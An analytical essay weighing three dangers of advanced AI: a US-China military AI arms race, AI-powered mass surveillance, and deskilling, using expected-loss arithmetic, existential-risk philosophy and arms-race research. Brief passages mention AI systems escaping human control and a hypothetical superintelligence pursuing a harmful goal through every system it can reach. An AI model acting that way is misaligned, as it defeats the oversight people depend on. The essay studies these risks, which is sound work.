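# Does Advanced AI Threaten Us More Through Arms Races, Surveillance or Lost Skills?

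## The three dangers and how they differ

Advanced AI, meaning AI systems at or beyond the level of the strongest models of 2026, could do great harm even if it never turned against its makers. Rival states might build it into their armed forces and start a war by accident. Governments might use it to watch everyone at once. People might hand over so much of their work to AI that they lose the skills to correct it or to manage without it when it fails. Researchers disagree about which of these dangers is the greatest. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a war is, and partly about values, because sudden death, lasting oppression and slow decline are different kinds of loss.

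As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that plan and carry out a long series of steps on a computer to reach a goal set by a person. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that AI has more than a billion users.

### Where the comparison comes from

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, covers all three dangers. It sorts catastrophic risks by source: deliberate misuse of AI, competition that pushes states and companies to deploy it unsafely, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Competition includes both military arms races and "enfeeblement", in which people have delegated so much to AI that they have little reason to learn anything and no longer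 understand how their civilisation works. Surveillance comes under misuse, as one way a small group could concentrate power and keep it.

The overview also gives a rough ranking. It says that a failure to stop AI races, commercial as well as military, would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. This is the authors' own view, given without probabilities in a paper for a wide audience.

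Other lists group the dangers differently. Dafoe's earlier *AI Governance* includes war between great powers and totalitarianism made more durable by surveillance, but has no heading for lost skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes enfeeblement and concentrated power as "systemic" risks, which grow out of AI's spread through society and don't require any single system to misbehave. It classes racing as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. If racing is partly an amplifier, a comparison can count the same harm twice, once under racing and again under the risk that racing made worse. The same caution applies to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct. It is a separate danger, though an arms race or a shortage of skilled people might make it more likely.

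### A military AI arms race

In an AI arms race, rival states build up military AI mainly in response to each other. The United States and China are the usual example. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how the White House wants rapid adoption and China is mobilizing its industry to become a world-class military power, while cheap, semi-autonomous drones are already changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East.

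The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued against calling military AI competition a "race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, raising their military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry rather than pressures at home. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. A state that merely modernises its forces is not racing by this standard, even if it has a particular competitor in mind. Scharre found that military AI spending was far too small to qualify, at about 0.7 percent of the American defence budget in 2020. In a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and preferred the term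 "adoption competition".

The objection is sound as far as spending goes. But Wallace's measure suits battleships and missiles, which outsiders can count, better than a general-purpose technology whose costs are spread across many budgets. Scharre concedes that AI defence spending is hard to calculate, and the harms that worry him do not depend on how much is spent. He fears wars that move too fast for people to control, and weapons that armies field before testing them properly. Both can result from what each side expects the other to deploy. The broader definition therefore still requires each side to react to the other, but it sets no spending threshold.

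Political scientists call the trap behind that reaction a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so both arm. In September 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces must assume they "will be hunted by autonomous systems", as Harper (2026) reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*. An army that prepares for such machines by fielding its own gives its rivals the same reason to prepare. Weakening a rival sometimes makes sense because it may deter an attack, but it backfires when the rival responds and neither side ends up safer, or both end up with a worse kind of war.

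Companies are running a different race, competing for customers by building and selling the strongest general model. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this race under its own heading and quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" at the launch of an AI search engine in February 2023. Most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, so adding it to the military total, as Scharre points out, would make the phrase "arms race" less apt. The two races do share a technology, however. Dafoe notes that technologies of this general kind have peaceful and military uses that are difficult to separate, which makes arms control especially hard. For example, a model that checks a bank's software for flaws can also look for flaws in an enemy's network. A race is therefore military when its purpose is for states to arm against each other, whatever technology it shares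 with commerce.

### Mass surveillance

Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing data on a whole population rather than on named suspects. Emmerson (2014) draws the boundary at prior suspicion in *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism*, which he wrote as the United Nations' special rapporteur on that subject. Police must almost always get authorisation before tapping a suspect's phone, so a judge or official can weigh the intrusion against the facts of the case. A state that taps the cables carrying everybody's messages has no individual case to weigh, so it can justify only the system as a whole. Emmerson was writing about the telephone and internet programmes that newspapers had exposed in 2013, but his test works equally well for cameras.

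Hong Kong is a current example of AI surveillance. On 16 November 2026 its police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a camera network that dates from 2024. According to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026), the AI functions monitor crowds, read licence plates and track criminal suspects. To find a few suspects in a street, the software has to process the faces of everyone who walks down it. In Zhao's *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026), the police told a Chinese state newspaper that the uses include crime, public order, national security and the search for missing children. They also said that officers review whatever the system flags and that the force keeps personal data for at most six months. These promises come from the network's operator, so they are weak evidence of how it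 will work in practice.

Surveillance can serve repression, but the two are distinct. Repression means punishing or preventing opposition, which rulers did for centuries without cameras. Surveillance supplies information, and someone must still decide to act on it. A facial match could lead an officer to a lost child or to a protester. Indian police used facial recognition to identify people on their way to protests and arrest them before they arrived, according to a Tech Policy Press report that Anna (2026) summarised in the newsletter issue *The global net*. The arrests followed almost immediately, but police needed separate powers to make them, and a court or legislature could have limited those powers without limiting the surveillance.

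The separation also explains why a mild system can still be dangerous. Emmerson warned of "purpose creep", in which authorities use powers justified as counter-terrorism for much less weighty ends. The cameras outlast the government that installed them, and the data may too if a later government changes the rules on keeping it. Emmerson thought mass collection was a potentially disproportionate intrusion on privacy even before anyone misused the data. In a comparison with war, however, the larger worry is that surveillance could lead to a regime that nobody can remove. This is one form of lock-in, a political or social state that is very hard or impossible to reverse.

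### Deskilling

Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the work. Chalkidis and Søgaard write that a skill weakens gradually as people practise it less, and seldom disappears completely. In the example researchers discuss most, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun to use it routinely. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that this was a single observational study and that its meaning remains contested.

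Many such losses are harmless. Adults who already understand arithmetic can use a calculator with little or no damage to their abilities, and people working with AI often achieve more than they did before. Deskilling becomes a danger when people are losing a skill they would need to notice an AI's mistake or to carry on without the AI.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Fully skilled people can have this bias, so it is not itself a loss of skill, but it can lead to one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, traces deskilling to the repetition of this habit. Each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but together they reduce the skill. The bias also matters in war. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm,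 whereas an officer with a strong automation bias would have passed the warning on.

Deskilling differs from unemployment because a worker can lose skills while keeping the job, and a worker replaced by a machine may keep the skills, at least for a time. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, describes one who still had a job but let the AI write interview questions about a technology instead of learning about it. "I'm just reading from a prompter," the recruiter said, adding that the employer might as well do without a human. Other participants thought that AI might bring new skills in place of the old. Deskilling and unemployment also call for different remedies, because income support for people without work would not preserve their skills.

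That recruiter had never learned the technology, so had no skill in it to lose. The study classes the case as deskilling, but never-skilling describes it better. The glossary to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which covers what medicine can learn from aviation, defines never-skilling as a failure to acquire foundational skills because technology mediates or replaces the original learning process. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists it beside deskilling as a risk when trainees hand clinical reasoning to AI. According to *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025), young doctors learn by working through harder and harder cases under supervision, and if an AI keeps supplying the answers, they may miss the practice that builds judgement.

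Never-skilling may be the harder of the two to correct. An experienced doctor has a record of past performance, so a decline shows up, and *AI as Teammate* describes bringing back the practice as a simple remedy in principle. A trainee who never became competent has no such record and no old habit to revive. If a whole generation trains this way, the people who could teach the skill will eventually retire.

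### Why they are hard to compare

War is the most sudden of the three dangers. An arms race may take years to build, but the killing could begin within minutes if automated forces reacted to each other's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified one another's moves and a trillion dollars of share value disappeared in minutes. The market recovered quickly, but most of the harm from a war that started the same way would be deaths, which can't be reversed.

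Surveillance tends to grow in stages, as it did in Hong Kong, where facial recognition came two years after the surveillance network launched. It takes away freedom, and the loss is hard to date or count. For example, nobody counts the meetings people skip because of a camera outside the door.

Deskilling is the most diffuse of the three dangers, and the people it affects often choose the tools that cause it. A doctor, student or recruiter who saves an hour has little reason to think about the combined effect of millions of such hours. They are not entirely free to refuse, since an employer may insist on the tool or a colleague who uses it may work faster. Even so, someone who warns against deskilling has to argue with users about their own convenience, whereas an opponent of mass surveillance can object that a government is doing something to people without their consent.

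These contrasts don't always hold. A slow loss of skill might end in a sudden disaster if the AI in hospitals or power grids failed when too few people remembered how to take over. Residents may ask for surveillance cameras rather than have them imposed. There is also no accepted way to weigh deaths against the number of people under surveillance, or against a profession's loss of the ability to work without AI.

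The evidence for the three dangers is also uneven. No two great powers have fought each other with advanced AI, so estimates of the danger from arms races rest on theory, older wars and simulations. Mass surveillance already exists, and researchers can study it directly where governments do not keep it secret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* counts the colonoscopy study, a pattern known from aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings as evidence of deskilling, and a large body of results on earlier technologies as evidence against it.

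The amount of research on a danger also doesn't show how large the danger is. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found 10 on threats to thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling. The count understates what people know, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and specialists in medicine or aviation mostly publish elsewhere. But part of Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanation for the low count is plausible. A fading skill is hard to identify early, whereas testers can see a violent or hateful answer on the screen.

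## What makes one danger greater than another

Two people can agree on every fact and still rank the three dangers differently because they are measuring different things. Someone who calls war the greatest danger may mean that it is the most likely, that it would kill the most people, or that it could come soonest. Someone who ranks surveillance first may be thinking of how long a dictatorship could last and whether anyone could undo it. People who rank deskilling first usually point to the number of people it affects.

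The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes risks by their scope, severity and probability. Scope ranges from one person to almost all future generations, so it covers duration as well as numbers. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to "crushing", which includes both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. Reversibility has no separate variable, but it affects scope, because a world tyranny that soon falls harms far fewer people than one that never does. Bostrom leaves out timing, assuming for simplicity that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it. Timing still matters in practice, because a distant danger leaves more time to prepare and more time for the forecast to turn out wrong.

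### Expected loss

The usual way to combine a harm's probability and size is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers a medical example. If an AI gives wrong advice in 1 percent of consultations, and each error costs an average of $500,000 in liability claims, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital that runs thousands of consultations can budget on that average, even though almost all of them cost nothing and a few cost far more. Wars between great powers are too rare for anyone to observe such an average, so their expected loss is useful only for comparing them with other dangers.

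The comparison also needs a common unit, and the example below uses life-years. A death counts as the loss of the years the person would otherwise have lived, and a year that is a tenth worse than it should have been counts as the loss of a tenth of a life-year. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each danger occurs alone.

| Danger | Chance | People harmed | Loss for each person | Expected loss |
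|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 2% | 100 million deaths | 40 years of life | 80 million life-years |
| Dictatorship | 0.2% | 4 billion | a tenth of each year's value | 0.8 million life-years per year of rule |
| Deskilling | 30% | 4 billion | a thousandth of each year's value, for 20 years | 24 million life-years |

For war, a 2 percent chance of 100 million deaths is 2 million expected deaths, or 80 million life-years if each death costs 40 years. Deskilling is fifteen times as likely and reaches forty times as many people, but its expected loss is less than a third of war's because each person loses so little. The expected loss from dictatorship grows the longer it lasts, exceeding that of deskilling after 30 years and that of war after 100. If the dictatorship lasts 1,000 years, its expected loss is ten times that of war, although it is only a tenth as likely.

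Nobody knows how long the dictatorship would last, and an average can mislead. Suppose 99 out of 100 such regimes would fall after 20 years and one would last 10,000. The average is about 120 years, which is enough to put dictatorship ahead of war, but only because of the one regime that lasts. The other 99 would fall long before the crossover.

Some of the other inputs are easier to estimate. Demographers can estimate how long the dead would have lived, and trials can measure how much worse people perform once they stop practising a task. Historians and military analysts can estimate a war's death toll, though only within a wide range. The probabilities of war and dictatorship are much harder to estimate because there is no series of past cases with advanced AI to count. The tenth and the thousandth are judgements more than estimates. They depend on how much of a life's value comes from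 freedom or competence, which more data would only partly settle.

Low probabilities need particular care because, as Bostrom points out, the reasoning behind a very small probability may contain a hidden flaw, and the chance of such a flaw can easily exceed the probability itself. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the reasoning behind the invented 0.2 percent for dictatorship is wrong and the true figure is 5 percent, the overall probability rises to 0.68 percent. Dictatorship then passes war after about 30 years instead of 100.

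### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom is mainly concerned with the most severe kind of harm, existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses most of its future prospects. Extinction is one way this could happen. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) adds the permanent collapse of civilisation and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but stays in a terrible form. War could lead to extinction or collapse, and surveillance could lead to dystopia. Lost skills could contribute to a collapse if too few people knew how to rebuild.

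A thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, explains why these outcomes get a category of their own. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time during those billion years, extinction would prevent at least ten million billion lives of normal length. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

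By this standard most wars are not existential, including the one in the worked example, which would kill just over 1 percent of the world's population. A dictatorship that ruled the world for 500 years and then fell would probably not qualify either. It would have to be permanent or nearly so, and nobody could be certain of that when it took power. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably goes on hoping for its fall. Intuitively, she argues, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, not when people learned the truth. She suggests that an existential catastrophe may be best defined as roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50 or 90 percent. On that definition, a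 takeover that was very likely to be permanent could qualify even if the dictatorship later fell.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh argues that research on AI has concentrated on one path to existential catastrophe, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. In it, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, typically the creation of a superintelligent AI that pursues a harmful goal through every system it can reach. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

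She illustrates the gradual path with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has spread through democracies and autocracies alike, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A society that these problems hadn't already weakened might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

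The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows only that such a path is conceivable. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that shocks now travel further, but it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible, because the world recovered from most of that disruption.

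Of the three dangers, deskilling best fits the accumulative pattern, although Kasirzadeh's scenario does not include it. Civilisation won't end because doctors read scans less well, but a society that had lost many such skills would cope worse if its AI systems failed. If deskilling does weaken a society in this way, the extra harm it adds to some other shock may exceed the 24 million life-years in the worked example.

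War is harder to classify as a decisive or an accumulative risk. It can begin suddenly, but the decisive hypothesis concerns a superintelligent system rather than states fighting each other. An arms race can also raise the danger gradually before a war suddenly breaks out, and Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the spread of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the danger.

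Surveillance only partly fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe. She describes a gradual cycle in which governments watch more, citizens resist, and governments respond with tighter control. But her accumulative path ends in collapse, whereas the worst result of surveillance is a regime that never collapses. Her scheme has no clear place for gradual change that ends in a stable regime. She proposes that monitors look for signs of a society becoming fragile, but they might miss a dictatorship that looks more orderly as it becomes harder to remove.

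### Objections to a single scale

The life-year calculation assumes that oppression and death differ only in amount, which many people would deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a well-known argument for their view, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, yet it doesn't seem to be. Similarly, suppose that neither a war with 100 million deaths nor a century of dictatorship seems worse than the other. Sparing one of the 100 million would hardly make the dictatorship worse than the war, so the two were not exactly equal.

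Some philosophers reply that such comparisons are merely vague, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Others hold that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. On either view, a large enough difference can still settle the comparison. Nearly everyone would accept a week of dictatorship to prevent a war that killed 100 million people. A sensible response is to use a range instead of a single number. If a year under the dictatorship loses between a fiftieth and a half of its value, the dictatorship becomes worse than war after somewhere between 20 and 500 years. Even with a range that wide, war is worse than a regime that lasts 5 years, and a regime that lasts 5,000 years is worse than war.

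A range won't satisfy someone who thinks that no number of small harms can outweigh a death. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but that would make all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. This intuition most weakens the case for ranking deskilling as the greater danger. Each person in the worked example loses a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, every year, which comes to roughly a week over 20 years. If losses that small don't add up, the 24 million life-years no longer count in the comparison.

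Many philosophers who share the intuition still let harms add up when each one is serious enough, as when ten people face paralysis and one faces death. Losing a tenth of every year to a dictatorship may well be that serious. Deskilling would harm people less evenly. Most might lose almost nothing, while a few would die because a doctor missed a tumour.

Another objection is that a tiny probability of endless harm can outweigh every other consideration. If we assign the dictatorship a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a million years, its expected loss is 400 million life-years, five times that of the war, yet nobody could check that probability. Bostrom comes close to accepting this result. He writes that one might value even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives for certain, though he calls giving priority to such risks a rule of thumb and not an absolute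 principle.

Curran gives a reason to resist ranking dangers by expected deaths alone. A philanthropist can save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it lowers each person's risk by only one in two million. If we compare people's claims one at a time, the patients come first. However, this view could excuse neglecting any danger whose risk is spread thinly enough. Across the world's 8 billion people, even the war in the worked example gives each person only a one-in-4,000 chance of dying.

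The possibility of endless harm doesn't automatically make dictatorship the greatest of the three dangers, because war and lost skills also have some small chance of ending civilisation for good. Ranking them requires evidence about which could most plausibly cause permanent harm. Analysts can also do the calculation with and without the possibility of endless harm, so that readers see how much it affects the result.

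People also disagree about how much future generations count, and the ranking in the worked example depends on this. The expected loss from the dictatorship exceeds that from war only after a century, when nearly everyone alive at the takeover has died. If those people had 40 years left on average, like the victims of the war, they account for 32 million life-years of the dictatorship's expected loss. Someone who counts only people alive now would therefore rank war first, however long the regime lasted.

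In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that future people should count. If a child cuts a foot on broken glass that someone left in a forest, the injury seems no less bad because it happens 100 years later. The example is persuasive about people who will exist anyway, but it does little to show whether it is bad for people never to exist, which is the main loss in Parfit's argument about extinction. Greaves notes that people who don't regard extinction as enormously bad are still likely to count a lasting totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, because its victims would exist and suffer. Concern about extinction also doesn't depend wholly on future people. 80,000 Hours calculates that a 1 percent cut in the chance of something that would kill everyone is worth about 80 million lives among people alive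 today.

### Danger and priority

The greatest danger might not be the one where another researcher or dollar would do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability, which other writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into the problem, and it matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities.

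The order can change if dangers are ranked by how much good an extra person would do, as some more invented numbers show. Suppose that 10,000 people work on preventing the war and 100 on preventing deskilling, and that doubling either group would remove 1 percent of the expected loss. The 10,000 extra people working on war would save 800,000 life-years, or 80 each. The 100 extra people working on deskilling would save 240,000, or 2,400 each, which is thirty times as much per person even though deskilling is the smaller danger.

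Figures for neglectedness are rough. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research how to keep AI systems aligned with human aims and under human control, and that only tens focus directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. The smaller figure leaves out privacy lawyers and human rights groups, whose work may help to prevent a surveillance dictatorship. A problem may also be neglected for a good reason. Ageing causes enormous harm, but 80,000 Hours says it attracts few researchers partly because many scientists think it very hard to solve. A well-chosen, narrowly defined problem also tends to score better than a broad one, so "deskilling among doctors" could easily look more pressing than "deskilling".

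In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a public statement that called for making AI extinction risk a global priority. They argued that priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that harms from existing systems should come first because people can reduce them now. Part of their case was that runaway AI was still a long way off, which is less convincing after the progress since 2023. They also argued that a society that won't deal with the AI harms it already has gives little reason for confidence about later ones, and this argument has held up better. It favours work on surveillance and deskilling, which people can study and correct as they go. It applies less well to a great-power war, where the first failure could kill millions before anyone had learned from it.

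## Whether an AI arms race makes war between great powers more likely

The argument that military AI competition could lead to a disastrous war has four premises:

1. States are racing to build up military AI.
2. Arms races make war more likely.
3. AI makes this race more dangerous than earlier ones.
4. A war between great powers could be catastrophic.

The great powers that matter most here are the United States, China and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons. Someone who rejects the second premise can still worry that AI makes war more likely. AI might leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis even without an arms race, although a race would bring the systems into service sooner.

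### Are states racing?

In January the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted a strategy of becoming an "AI-first" force. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". He ordered seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He also told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and ordered the creation of a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

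In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials want it operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

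Other states have made similar moves. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia set up its own in 2025. China's 2019 defence white paper described warfare as becoming "intelligentized", and its army paraded large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft through Beijing in September 2025. Ukraine and Russia are plainly arming in response to each other, but they are already at war, so they are poor evidence about a peacetime race between the United States and China.

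Scharre's estimate that AI takes about 1 percent of the American defence budget predates a large increase in planned drone spending. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the administration's request for fiscal 2027 included more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov put the figure at more than $74 billion, triple the year before, and cited a report that nearly $55 billion would go to one group developing autonomous weapons. The total request in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) was $1,450 billion, so drones and counter-drone weapons would take about 5 percent.

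AI's share must be smaller, because much of that money would buy airframes, explosives and jammers. According to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, the request also relied on $350 billion from a special budget bill, which senior Republicans had ruled out by June. Lackey complained that a separate emergency request that month included no dedicated money for the AI software that the president had just ordered the armed forces to adopt. His company sells such software, so he has a financial interest. Still, the omission fits Scharre's view that the real competition is over adoption, since a military can buy drones much faster than it can reorganise to use AI.

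Wallace's definition of an arms race also requires both sides to raise military spending at abnormal rates. The American request would raise total defence spending by nearly half, far above his threshold, if Congress approved all of it. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, below the threshold, although outside analysts generally believe China spends more than it announces.

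It is less certain that there is a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find no clear public sign that China is trying to build it first. They cite research that traces the claim that such a race exists almost entirely to American sources, including technology companies that may profit from the claim. This does not show that the Chinese army is holding back on drones. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it concludes that the United States already is.

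The first premise is therefore true if "race" broadly means rivals reacting to each other, but the evidence for a race in Wallace's sense is much weaker.

### What the history of arms races shows

Wallace began the statistical debate over whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 he examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race (82 percent), but in only 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

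Critics soon found that much of the gap came from how Wallace counted wars. He split large wars into pairs of states, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases even though the pairs were hardly independent. His index could also show an arms race when only one side was arming. In 1983 Paul Diehl merged the pairs and required both sides to have built up their forces. He found that 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war (25 percent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). One fewer war in the first group would have lowered its rate to 17 percent, almost closing the gap.

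Later researchers tried to find out when arms races make war more likely. Susan Sample (1997) found that build-ups were associated with escalation among great powers before 1945, but found little sign of this afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons. In *Just Part of the Game?*, Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) compared arms races inside and outside established rivalries. They found the link with war mainly within rivalries, especially those that had already lasted a long time.

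Even a strong correlation might not mean that the arms caused the war. Two states that claim the same province may both arm and fight because of that claim. A government that has already chosen war will also arm first, as Germany did in the 1930s. The samples also include only disputes. If a build-up deters a rival from starting one, that success never enters the data, and arms races look more dangerous than they are.

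The findings are mixed for the United States and China. Their rivalry is old and includes a dispute over Taiwan, which puts them in the more dangerous group. But both have nuclear weapons, and the link between arms races and war was weak among great powers after 1945. The second premise is plausible for long-standing rivals, but the statistics don't establish it, and they are even weaker evidence about a race in software that hardly appears in military budgets.

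### Less time to decide

Much of the case therefore depends on what AI might do in a crisis. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays by researchers who disagree about this. In one, Miles Brundage warns of a military version of the 2010 Flash Crash, a "flash war" between automated forces that hotlines between leaders might be too slow to stop.

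Competition pushes armies toward automated weapons even if their officers would rather keep control. If one side's weapons react in seconds, an opponent that waits for human approval may lose its own weapons before it can fire them. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre pointed out that warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s, because people are too slow. Armies have seldom used such modes in combat, and there have been accidents, as in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly forces.

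The worst case is automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep the promise. They note that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system as a step towards automatic retaliation, and that a weaker state falling further behind might want one too.

AI could also shorten the time for decisions by giving false warnings. Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers earned credit for filing reports, so they filled VRYAN with worthless data. A modern system might analyse its data much better, but nobody could test it properly because there are no past nuclear surprise attacks to use.

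Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, however, sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders have to decide that force is a good idea, and after a clash between machines they could still decide to stop. Scharre said that people still pilot most drones in Ukraine remotely, and he expects fully machine-speed war to take decades to arrive.

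Mueller's history is reassuring about the past, but none of those wars involved forces that could do serious damage before a leader heard about it. After such a clash, leaders could still choose whether to go to war, but people would already be dead and the leaders would have little idea who had started the shooting. Their decision would depend heavily on the advice they received, and researchers have begun using simulated crises to study what AI models would recommend.

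### Uncertainty about who is stronger

The next two mechanisms come from the political scientist James Fearon. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, the stronger state would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40 minus 10). Both would be better off with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 and the weaker one the rest.

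The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the stronger state thinks its drones give it a 75 percent chance of winning, while its rival trusts its own software and puts the stronger state's chance at 45 percent. The stronger state won't accept less than 65 and its rival won't give up more than 55, so no settlement satisfies both.

AI could make such disagreements more common. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count each other's ships and tanks, but have no good way to find out whose swarming software is better except by fighting. Rendall and colleagues add that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already disabled its weapons, and so overrate its own strength.

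AI may also reveal military preparations. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies saw the preparations, and the government shared their findings with its allies. AI that sorts satellite images faster would make it even harder to gather an army in secret. Fearon, writing 30 years later for Perry World House, suggests that the fear of hidden cyberattacks might even be a mild force for peace, because a general who can't be sure his own systems will work has a reason not to start a war.

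Uncertainty favours a settlement if it makes leaders on both sides doubtful, but can prevent one if they are confident anyway. Scharre worries about such confidence because people often overestimate what AI can do. He gives the example of drivers who died after trusting Tesla's Autopilot too much.

### Fear of a coming power shift

A bargain can also fail because neither side can promise to keep it. In the same example, suppose the weaker state is about to make a breakthrough that would cut the stronger state's chance of victory from 60 to 20 percent. Fighting now is worth 50 to the stronger state, but after the breakthrough its rival will give up at most 30. The rival can offer a generous settlement today, but nothing would stop it from demanding a new one later. The stronger state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

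Brundage thinks AI makes this problem worse because it advances so quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop arms control, military contacts and an understanding of deterrence. An AI breakthrough might change the balance of power within weeks or months, or a frightened government might believe it had.

Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but see several reasons to doubt that an AI arms race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Bombing a rival's data centres might not end its AI programme, and it could start a nuclear war. Mueller adds that China may be content to let American companies develop the technology first, then copy their work and put it to better use.

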